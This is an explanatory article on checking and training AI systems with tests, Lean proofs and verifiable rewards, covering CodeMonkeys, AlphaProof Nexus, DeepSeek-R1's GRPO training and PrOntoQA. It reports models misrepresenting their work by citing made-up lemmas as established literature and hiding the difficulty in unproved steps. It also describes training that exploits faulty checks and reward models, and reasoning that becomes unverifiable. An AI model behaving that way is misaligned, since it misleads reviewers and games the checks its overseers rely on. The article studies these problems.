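The ceiling applies when a selector can use only the results of a fixed set of tests. CodeMonkeys can do better because its final stage compares programs that have already passed and writes a new test where they differ. That test may also be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues studied only tests written by people, but they expect tests written by models to cause additional problems, including rejecting correct programs.

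### Tests that accept bad code and reject good code

The wrong programs in these experiments mostly had ordinary bugs. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another solution sorted number words but dropped any that appeared twice. Programs that passed only the original tests also tended to be less readable than correct ones. For example, they were less likely to follow the naming style the prompt asked for.

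Real software projects have larger test suites, but these also have gaps. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench and found 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as correct. In August 2025, the research organisation METR compared tests with manual review on 18 tasks from open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of its code ready to merge. Much of this code did what the task required, but it often lacked new tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards for code quality, none of which the existing tests measured.

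Tests can also reject correct code. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models failed, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full 500. CodeMonkeys' 57.4% and 69.8% both depend on these tests, and either figure could be too high or too low because the tests can wrongly accept or reject code.

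Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less serious for a system that keeps sampling, since another correct program may pass. This holds only if the tests accept some correct programs. They note that a verifier might reject every correct solution to a problem but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. Their own data include a similar case. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, whichever model had written it, mainly because of a fault in the code that compared large numbers. The researchers removed these tasks, but a system that used such a suite to select programs would have kept rejecting correct ones however many it sampled.

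### Proofs that a compiler checks

Unlike a test suite, which can miss cases, the proof checker Lean checks a proof for every case the theorem covers. A Lean proof is a series of commands, called tactics, that reduce the theorem to simpler goals until none remain. The word "sorry" can stand in for a missing part, and Lean will provisionally accept it. A proof is finished when Lean's compiler accepts it and it contains no "sorry".

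Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean to search for proofs of open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) first described it in May, and *Science* published the work in October (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*).

The basic version gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a Lean file in which "sorry" stands in for the whole proof. The model reasons about the problem and edits the file, and Lean tries to compile the result. If that fails, the model receives the error message and uses it for the next edit. A message might show that a tactic did not apply or that a goal is still open, so the model can keep the parts that work. At the end of an unsuccessful session, the model adds a comment to the file with lessons from the attempt, and the next session starts from that file. Many copies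 can work separately, and the search ends when one finishes a proof. Another program then checks that the model has not altered the theorem or added an assumption.

In the full version, the model can also send a gap in its proof to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained with reinforcement learning to prove theorems in Lean. AlphaProof may return a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that the model was trying to prove something false.

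The other addition is a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Lean can check whether a proof is complete but not which of two incomplete ones is more promising, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks them seven at a time on qualities such as plausibility and clarity. The system converts the rankings into chess-style Elo ratings and starts new sessions mainly from highly rated drafts, with some preference for drafts it has rarely tried. These noisy rankings influence where the system searches. Only Lean determines whether a proof is finished, so a bad ranking can waste money but can't get a false proof accepted.

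Erdős problem 125 shows how the revision works. It concerns two sets: the whole numbers that contain only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3, and those with the same property in base 4. The problem considers every sum of a number from the first set and a number from the second, and asks whether the share of whole numbers that are such sums stays above some positive level as one counts higher. In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues show, the model guessed that it does not and set out several intermediate claims, or lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but the one that contained most of the difficulty. The model then broke that lemma into smaller ones, starting with the claim that some powers of 3 and 4 have a ratio close to 1, and AlphaProof proved them all after further edits.

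### What the proof search found

The researchers ran the full version on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by early February 2026, and it proved nine (2.5%). They also had Gemini pick 500 unproved conjectures from the *Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, avoiding trivial and famous ones, and translate them into Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, and among the remaining 492, the system proved 44 that people later confirmed were correctly translated and previously unproved.

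Two of the nine Erdős results settle questions that had been open for 56 years. Both questions belong to problem 12, and the answer to the second part implies the answer to the first, so the two results are not independent. A small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have settled both, although this became known after the researchers published the proofs. A problem's age is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. Two others of the nine results concern variants of the listed problems, and someone other than Erdős posed one of those variants.

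Each of the nine proofs cost a few hundred dollars to find, excluding the searches on the 344 problems that the system failed to solve. The researchers describe those failed searches as a significant cost in themselves. AlphaProof adds about $60 per problem.

The basic version also solved all nine problems when the researchers later gave it 100 attempts at each. The full version cost two to five times less on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. The comparison favours the full version in one respect, because it includes only problems that version had already solved. The researchers didn't run the basic version on the other 344 problems, so it might solve some that the full version missed.

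The basic version solved none of the nine with two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof solved none on its own, so a strong general model was evidently necessary. The experiment does not show how much Lean's error messages helped, because every version received them. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit both the messages and the rapid improvement of language models.

The failed attempts show why a complete check matters. The model often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. It also made up lemmas and left them unproved, claiming they were established results in the literature. A hurried reader might accept such a proof written in ordinary language, but in Lean the word "sorry" marks each unproved lemma until someone proves it.

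### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement expresses what a mathematician meant. Small details of the language can change the meaning. For instance, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Someone who overlooks this rule may formalize a conjecture as a statement that is easy to prove or disprove for reasons unrelated to the original problem.

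The original problem can also be ambiguous. Problem 125 mentioned only "density", and the Lean translation first used one standard definition. AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for that version. People then realised that the question should concern a different kind of density, and the system solved the corrected version too. It also settled a version of a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions. That version was about real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that the counterexample works.

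An error in the statement can make a result look much more impressive than it is. In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its Lean-based system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. In Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, says that the problem has two versions and that Aristotle solved the easier one. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem, and without it the answer follows from a known result. Lean had correctly checked the proof, but only for the statement it was given.

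This weakness is similar to over-optimisation of a reward model. If a formal statement is faulty, a long search for a proof is likely to find the fault, because a statement with a loophole is usually easier to prove than a real open problem. Such errors are therefore probably more common among the problems a system solves than among all those it attempts. It makes sense to check statements most carefully after a success, as Tsoukalas and colleagues did with the Erdős problems. For the integer sequences, they also required the system to prove that each formal definition gives the sequence's known first terms. This catches a wrong definition but not a wrong conjecture about a correctly defined sequence.

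*h1* (2026), on another theorem-proving system, reports proofs of eight open conjectures, two of them also only after people had corrected the formal statements. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses 68 conjectures in Lean. Where a public library offered several translations of a problem, one of the benchmark's authors chose the one that seemed to represent it best. One well-known problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark includes a separate statement for each number because its format requires something to prove or disprove.

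Formal proofs still save reviewers a great deal of time, because checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a long proof. Reviewers may have a lot to check. OpenAI's October 2026 release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contained 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web, many came with Lean proofs, but the company warned that results without them could contain errors. Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas* reports that mathematicians fear a flood of proofs that are often useless and hard to verify.

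### Filtering candidates and repairing them

A system can use a tool's feedback to filter candidates or to repair them. When filtering, it uses the feedback only to decide whether to keep a candidate, as when CodeMonkeys counts how many test scripts an edit passes. To repair a candidate, it adds the feedback to the prompt and the model writes a new version, as AlphaProof Nexus does with Lean's error messages. CodeMonkeys uses the same scripts for both, first to revise an edit and later to compare all ten edits.

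Repair can be far more efficient than sampling afresh if the model can use the feedback. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 5% of the time. Ten independent attempts then have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. If error messages raise the chance to 15% for every attempt after the first, a sequence of ten has a 78% chance. But if the first attempt commits the model to a bad approach and each revision has only a 1% chance, the sequence's chance is only 13%. Ehrlich and colleagues saw this problem in CodeMonkeys. Allowing more rounds did not help when Claude had already approved a wrong edit, whereas a new run let it start over. Many systems therefore use several independent runs, each with many repairs.

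Repair also weakens the evidence that a test provides. If a model keeps revising an edit until it passes one script, passing is weak evidence that the edit is right, particularly if the model can also change the script. The other nine scripts are better evidence because the model did not see them while writing that edit. In Lean, however, a proof that compiles after 3,000 rounds of repair is as valid as one that compiles the first time, provided that the statement is right.

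*CRITIC* (2023), by Gou, Shao and colleagues, was an early demonstration that language models can use several kinds of tool to repair their answers. The model answers a question, checks the answer with a tool, writes a critique based on what the tool returns, and revises. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program interpreter for mathematics. The answers improved, but when the model wrote critiques without tools, the gains were small and performance sometimes got worse. Search results are weaker feedback than a compiler's output because the model can misjudge which pages are relevant and whether to believe them.

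Checking a single answer in this way does not rank it against others. Stroebl and colleagues make this point about Chain-of-Verification, a related method in which a model checks individual facts and then rewrites its answer. The method produces a better answer but no score or verdict that a system could use to choose among many.

Since then, repair with precise tools has become the usual design for formal proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several Lean agents, two of which each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates. In another approach, one model finds an argument in ordinary language and a second system repairs it until Lean accepts it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument in January 2026 and Aristotle turned it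 into a Lean proof. That proof was reliable but hard to read, so the write-up's author worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable version.

Translating a full research paper takes more planning, because its proof may depend on dozens of intermediate results. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated the main theorems of two papers on Erdős problems. One proof ran to 8,513 lines of Lean, with 111 lemmas and theorems. The system received the target statements in a separate file, so repairs could change its proofs but not the theorems it had to prove.

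## Training a model on its own selected outputs

CodeMonkeys and AlphaProof Nexus run their checks on every new problem without changing their language models. A developer can instead run the checks during training, on problems with known answers, and adjust the model to write accepted answers more often. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If it works, the user gets a better answer from a single attempt and needs no selector.

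### How a group of answers trains a model

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, describes how researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train an open reasoning model. They first applied RLVR alone to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to continue text, using automatic checks and no example solutions. They called the result R1-Zero.

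At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded an answer if its final result matched the answer key or its code passed a set of tests, and gave a separate reward if the answer put its reasoning between the required markers. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, but the team left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. A later DeepSeek model addressed this problem with a trained grader.

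The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares each answer's reward r_i with the other rewards for the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A_i is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two answers in a group of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58.

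| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on training, and so does a rare failure. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This makes very hard problems nearly useless for training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including a success. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%.

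The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training on a correct answer also makes any bad steps in it more likely, because the program checked only the end. GRPO also limits how far one update can push an answer's probability, and it subtracts a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The DeepSeek team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the training without holding the model near its starting point.

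An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second large model to predict the reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because a model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. GRPO avoids the prediction by using the group's average reward as the baseline. When they tested both algorithms on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO once they tuned it carefully.

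Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Taking a majority vote over multiple answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward did not depend on them.

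DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that emerged from the reward alone. But it also reports that the base model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. So the base model had probably seen plenty of worked reasoning, and the reward may mostly have made it write that way more often.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. The team therefore built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

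DeepSeek's researchers first sampled several solutions from R1-Zero for each of several thousand problems, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style. They then trained the base model to imitate the rewritten solutions. The second stage was reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.

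In the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to build a training set from the second-stage model's answers. The team discarded wrong answers and those whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. When a rule could not check an answer, they used the company's DeepSeek-V3 model to compare it with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and programming. The team added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model afresh on the whole set.

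The last stage was more reinforcement learning, on a mixture of tasks. The reasoning questions still had automatic checks. For general requests, the team used reward models trained for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-V3, instead of people, provided the helpfulness labels. It judged each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled, and the team kept 66,000 pairs on which its preference was clear.

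| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | Imitating a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Imitating 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
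| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on all tasks | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% |

The mathematics score was already high after R1-Zero, and the later stages mostly recovered the points lost in training on the first small set of examples. The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points but the AIME score by less than two. A judge model scores AlpacaEval, and a judge model also supplied the helpfulness labels, so some of that gain could reflect biases the two models share. But R1 also did well with human voters, tying for first place a week after its release in the style-adjusted ranking of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers.

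The team also trained smaller models on the 800,000 examples, which is called distillation. They estimated the computing cost of R1-Zero, R1 and the example set at $294,000, excluding the much larger job of training the base model.

### What the reward and the penalty aim for

Reinforcement learning from preference labels uses the same idea with a learned score in place of the automatic check. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of learning from human feedback, give the usual objective:

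average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence is the penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its strength.

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives response y to some prompt, π_ref(y) for the original model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The optimum is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

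where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*.

Ideally, the training only reweights the original model's responses. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, their probabilities become 28%, 38% and 34%. With β = 0.5, they become 7%, 27% and 66%. A response with zero probability under the original model would stay at zero whatever its reward.

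If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.2 this factor is about 148, which would raise a success rate of 1% to 60%, but a rate of one in a million only to about 0.015%. The relative probabilities of the correct answers don't change. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the original model restricted to its correct answers, which is also the distribution that rejection sampling draws from. In the ideal case, imitating a large enough set of filtered samples therefore produces the same model as reinforcement learning with a tiny penalty.

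Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for the same optimum without training a reward model or sampling any answers. It starts from the equation for r(y) above. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains contains only the probabilities of the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l:

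loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

This is the reward-model loss from earlier, with each response's score replaced by β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. Both ratios start at 1, so the formula initially gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. With β = 0.1, doubling the preferred response's probability and halving the other's raises the preferred response's chance only to 53%. Reaching 73% requires the preferred response's ratio to be about 22,000 times the other's, which amounts to a small change at each word in a response of several hundred words.

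If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them, the model that minimises this loss is π\* for the reward the labels imply. DPO learns only from pairs collected beforehand, so it can't adjust as the model's answers change, whereas GRPO samples new answers at every step.

### Does the training add ability or only improve selection?

Reweighting cannot give probability to an answer that had none before. If the formula describes real training, RLVR makes a model choose better among answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the coverage of models before and after RLVR. If training had taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get hundreds of attempts.

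One study compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the Minerva mathematics problems than the trained one.

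One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The test set had 821 similar problems.

| Training steps | One attempt, training problems | 256 attempts, training problems | One attempt, test problems | 256 attempts, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
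| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on test problems came in the first 150 steps, with little loss of coverage. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems, but its single-attempt accuracy on test problems rose by only three points and its coverage of them fell by more than four. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems, so the later results look a lot like overfitting.

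The trained models also solved few problems that the originals missed. On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once, and the trained one solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published sample of programming results, the trained model solved 20 problems, 19 of which the original had also solved. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions. They tested only two problems, but the solutions looked like those the original was already most likely to write. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, on solutions written by R1, had higher coverage than its original at every number of attempts, which makes sense because R1 is a stronger model.

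The results reported by Yue and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion that current RLVR does not produce new reasoning. After 150 steps, the model trained with GRPO had slightly higher coverage than the original on a second set of problems, 97.2% to 96.2%, and one of the other algorithms beat the original on all three sets. At the exact optimum of the training objective, coverage would rise, because the model would become more likely to solve every problem that the original can solve at all. Any decline must come from real training falling short of that optimum, because it learns from a few samples at a time in a network where a change for one problem affects all the others.

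### Replies to the selection view

Some researchers think the training was too short or too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says this argument depends on unfamiliar tasks as well as training time. A lack of unfamiliar tasks may explain why longer training made results worse in the table above, where the model kept seeing the same 2,000 problems.

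Another reply is that coverage counts answers a model may have reached by luck over hundreds of attempts, which helps the original model more if its reasoning is worse. Counting an attempt only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct would address this. Yue and colleagues partly anticipated the objection by reading solutions to problems that each model could solve but got right less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Stricter counting would not have put the trained model ahead in this check. But the check covered only a few dozen problems, and one sound solution among hundreds of attempts was enough to pass. The programming results are better evidence against luck, because a program rarely passes a full set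 of tests by accident.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. They note that coverage saturates quickly. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success, so further training on that problem cannot raise its coverage and can only make the model's answers more alike. RLVR trains mostly on problems with at least one success in the group, so overall coverage could fall even while the model learned to solve some new problems.

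In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 20 passes over the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its single-attempt accuracy on two harder problem sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed on all 256 attempts, but it failed on all 256 attempts at a larger number that the original model had solved.

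They then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO would get no training signal from these problems, but in their set-up a wrong answer earns −1, so training can still push the model away from the answers it has tried. Coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. They also built a method on this idea that gives more weight to problems where extra coverage still seems possible. It improved average results across a wide range of attempt counts.

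These experiments are good evidence that the usual recipe wastes coverage, but weaker evidence that RLVR creates new ability. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and would then have a 40% chance of solving it in another 256 without further training. The original model could therefore probably already solve some of the "newly solvable" problems occasionally. Raising its success rate on such a problem from 0.2% to 2% is still selection among outputs it could already produce.

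*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions whether selection and new ability are opposites. Its argument is based on what it calls the multiplicative barrier, meaning that a solution succeeds only if every step is correct. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so even hundreds of attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 95%, the model succeeds about 8% of the time. It can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, even though training has only made it better at choosing steps it could already write.

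On this account, both sides can be right about the same model. Many small reweightings can make whole solutions common that the model once had almost no chance of producing, even though no single reweighting adds anything new.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces but not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic. That fits the selection view, at least for arithmetic. According to the survey, the dispute is unresolved and the answer probably depends on the task. RLVR improves selection where the original model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of that model's ability. Yue and colleagues' largest models had 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about R1-Zero or the much larger training runs since.

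Even if training only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, the model could still improve a lot. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. After 150 steps, the model trained with the best one answered 28.1% of the test problems correctly in one attempt, while the original model could solve 69.1% within 256 attempts.

### Right answers with reasoning that nobody can check

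An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning written before it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how training with this reward affects a model's reasoning. They trained small open models on 40 puzzle-like tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku, and scored the written reasoning in two ways.

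The first score measures whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each point and made the model answer. If the final answer was already as likely near the start, the rest of the reasoning had little effect on it. The second score measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers deleted the stated answer and asked another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out, first from the reasoning alone and then from the reasoning and the question together. If the two results differed, the reasoning was missing something.

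Training generally improved the accuracy of the main model, which had 3 billion parameters. But the score for use fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the score for completeness fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On many of the other tasks, the model apparently did not need to reason in writing. When the researchers trained it to answer immediately, it did about as well on the tasks with low scores, but much worse on the rest.

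On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers had the model imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini before RLVR. With 64 examples, the completeness score after RLVR was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without them, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either score to the reward also made the reasoning clearer without lowering accuracy. Larger models on harder problems may depend more on what they write, so the size of the effect could be quite different for them. Still, the finding weakens one common reason for trusting RLVR-trained models, that a reader can check how they reached an answer.

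### When the check itself has a gap

Any answer that passes the check counts as correct in training, even if it passes for the wrong reason. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one real solution and one that exploits a fault in the check. Both get an advantage of +1.73, so training makes both more likely.

Under the reweighting formula, correct answers and answers that exploit the fault become more likely by the same factor. The share of accepted answers that are correct therefore approaches p/(p + f), the same ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found for repeated sampling. If 10% of the original model's answers are correct (p) and 1% exploit the fault (f), the trained model is right about 91% of the time. If only 0.01% are correct and 1% still exploit the fault, it exploits the fault 99% of the time, so harder problems need better checks.

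The DeepSeek team scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules because they had found that models learn to exploit trained reward models during long runs. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. For the same reason, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They describe writing and other tasks without a reliable check as an open problem. Some developers have used the model's own majority vote as the reward when there is no answer key, but the majority answer can also be wrong.

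## Choosing among logically valid steps: the PrOntoQA experiments

In a proof, several steps may follow logically from what the model has already written, though perhaps only one leads to the conclusion it needs. A check on the final answer does not identify which step to write next. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) tested how well GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, made this choice without a label, reward model or tool. Most of the best model's steps were valid, but it often chose valid steps that did not help it reach the conclusion.

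### Generating proofs and reading them back

The researchers used a program to generate the questions in their dataset, PrOntoQA. The program first makes up an ontology, which here is a chain of 3 to 10 categories, each contained in the next. A category may also have a property. It then builds a proof by putting a named individual in one category and applying one rule at a time, moving up the chain, until the proof has the required number of steps. Templates turn the ontology into a list of English facts, and the proof into a true-or-false question with a worked answer.

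In the paper's example, the facts include that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, and mammals are vertebrates. Fae is a cat, and the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The correct proof goes from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" and then to "Fae is not herbivorous".

The templates are simple enough for another program to turn a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, back into logic. The program converts "Fae is a cat" to cat(fae) and "every cat is a carnivore" to ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)), then checks whether each new statement follows from earlier ones. It grades every step this way, without a human or a judge model.

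Saparov and He also had to remove a shortcut. In early versions, the property in the question appeared in only one fact, so InstructGPT could get almost every answer right by looking for the word "not" in that fact. The program therefore adds a decoy fact about an unrelated category. If the question is whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, the decoy might be "Every insect is not a vertebrate." To prevent models from recalling answers, many questions use invented words such as "wumpus". Others use true facts about real animals, or false ones such as "All mammals are cats."

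### Valid steps and useful steps

A step is valid if it follows from the facts and earlier steps. Saparov and He call a valid step strictly valid if it requires only the kind of rule used in the worked answers, which derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". A broadly valid step requires another sound rule, such as one that combines two general facts into a third. A step is atomic if it applies exactly one rule.

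The last property is utility. A step is misleading if it starts from premises in the correct proof but reaches a conclusion outside it, and correct otherwise.

| Step | Validity | Atomic? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is not herbivorous" | Strictly valid | Yes | Correct |
| From "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" | Strictly valid | Yes | Misleading |
| From "Fae is a cat" straight to "Fae is not herbivorous" | Strictly valid | No | Correct |
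| From two general facts to "Every cat is not herbivorous" | Broadly valid | No | Correct |
| "Every carnivore is a cat" | Invalid | – | – |

If the model continues from "Fae is a mammal" to "Fae is a vertebrate", the second step does not count as misleading because it starts outside the correct proof. The number of misleading steps therefore measures how often a model leaves the correct proof, but not how many steps it takes after that.

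### What went wrong in the proofs

Each model saw eight worked examples and then a new question. The researchers varied the number of steps (one, three or five), the order of the facts and the type of ontology, with 400 questions for each combination. Only text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, did better than chance, so the main results are about that model.

On five-step questions with invented words, about 93% of the model's steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Saparov and He found the first step in each failed proof that was not all three of strictly valid, atomic and correct. This was far more often a valid, atomic step that left the correct proof than any other kind. Smaller models were more likely to make their first error by taking an invalid step or skipping one.

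One failed proof shows how a valid step in the wrong direction can lead to an invalid one. The model had to decide whether Alex is hot. It correctly worked out that Alex is a dumpus, and one of the facts was "Every dumpus is not hot," so it was one step from the answer. Instead, it continued up the chain to "Alex is a vumpus" and "Alex is a numpus". There was no further rule about numpuses, so the model made one up, returned to a category it had already used, concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True". Counting only invalid steps would place the error at the made-up rule, but the proof had gone wrong two steps earlier, at "Alex is a vumpus".

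The model did much better with true ontologies, where its accuracy did not fall as proofs grew from three steps to five. When the words were invented and the facts were listed in the reverse order of the proof, it wrote a correct proof for only 54.5% of five-step questions. False ontologies were slightly harder than invented ones. Saparov and He think knowledge from training let the model skip steps in the true ontologies. Good results on a familiar subject are therefore weak evidence that a model can plan a proof about an unfamiliar one.

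The model sometimes recovered from a wrong turn, since some of its correct proofs contained misleading steps. But the more steps it had taken off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Logically, it could have returned at any time, because "Fae is a carnivore" is still true after the model has written "Fae is a mammal", and the model can still use it.

Two attempts to improve the model's planning made no clear difference. In the first, the researchers drew 40 chains of thought per question and chose the proof with the highest total probability across the samples, a form of self-consistency. In the second, the worked examples demonstrated depth-first search, which follows one branch and goes back to try another if it fails. Accuracy was 56% with the first method and 55% with the second, compared with 54.5% before. Each test used only 100 questions, so it could have missed a real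 benefit of ten points. The samples showed that when the model got a question wrong, it had usually given the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so searching for the most probable proof would not have helped.

### Why a validity checker cannot choose the next step

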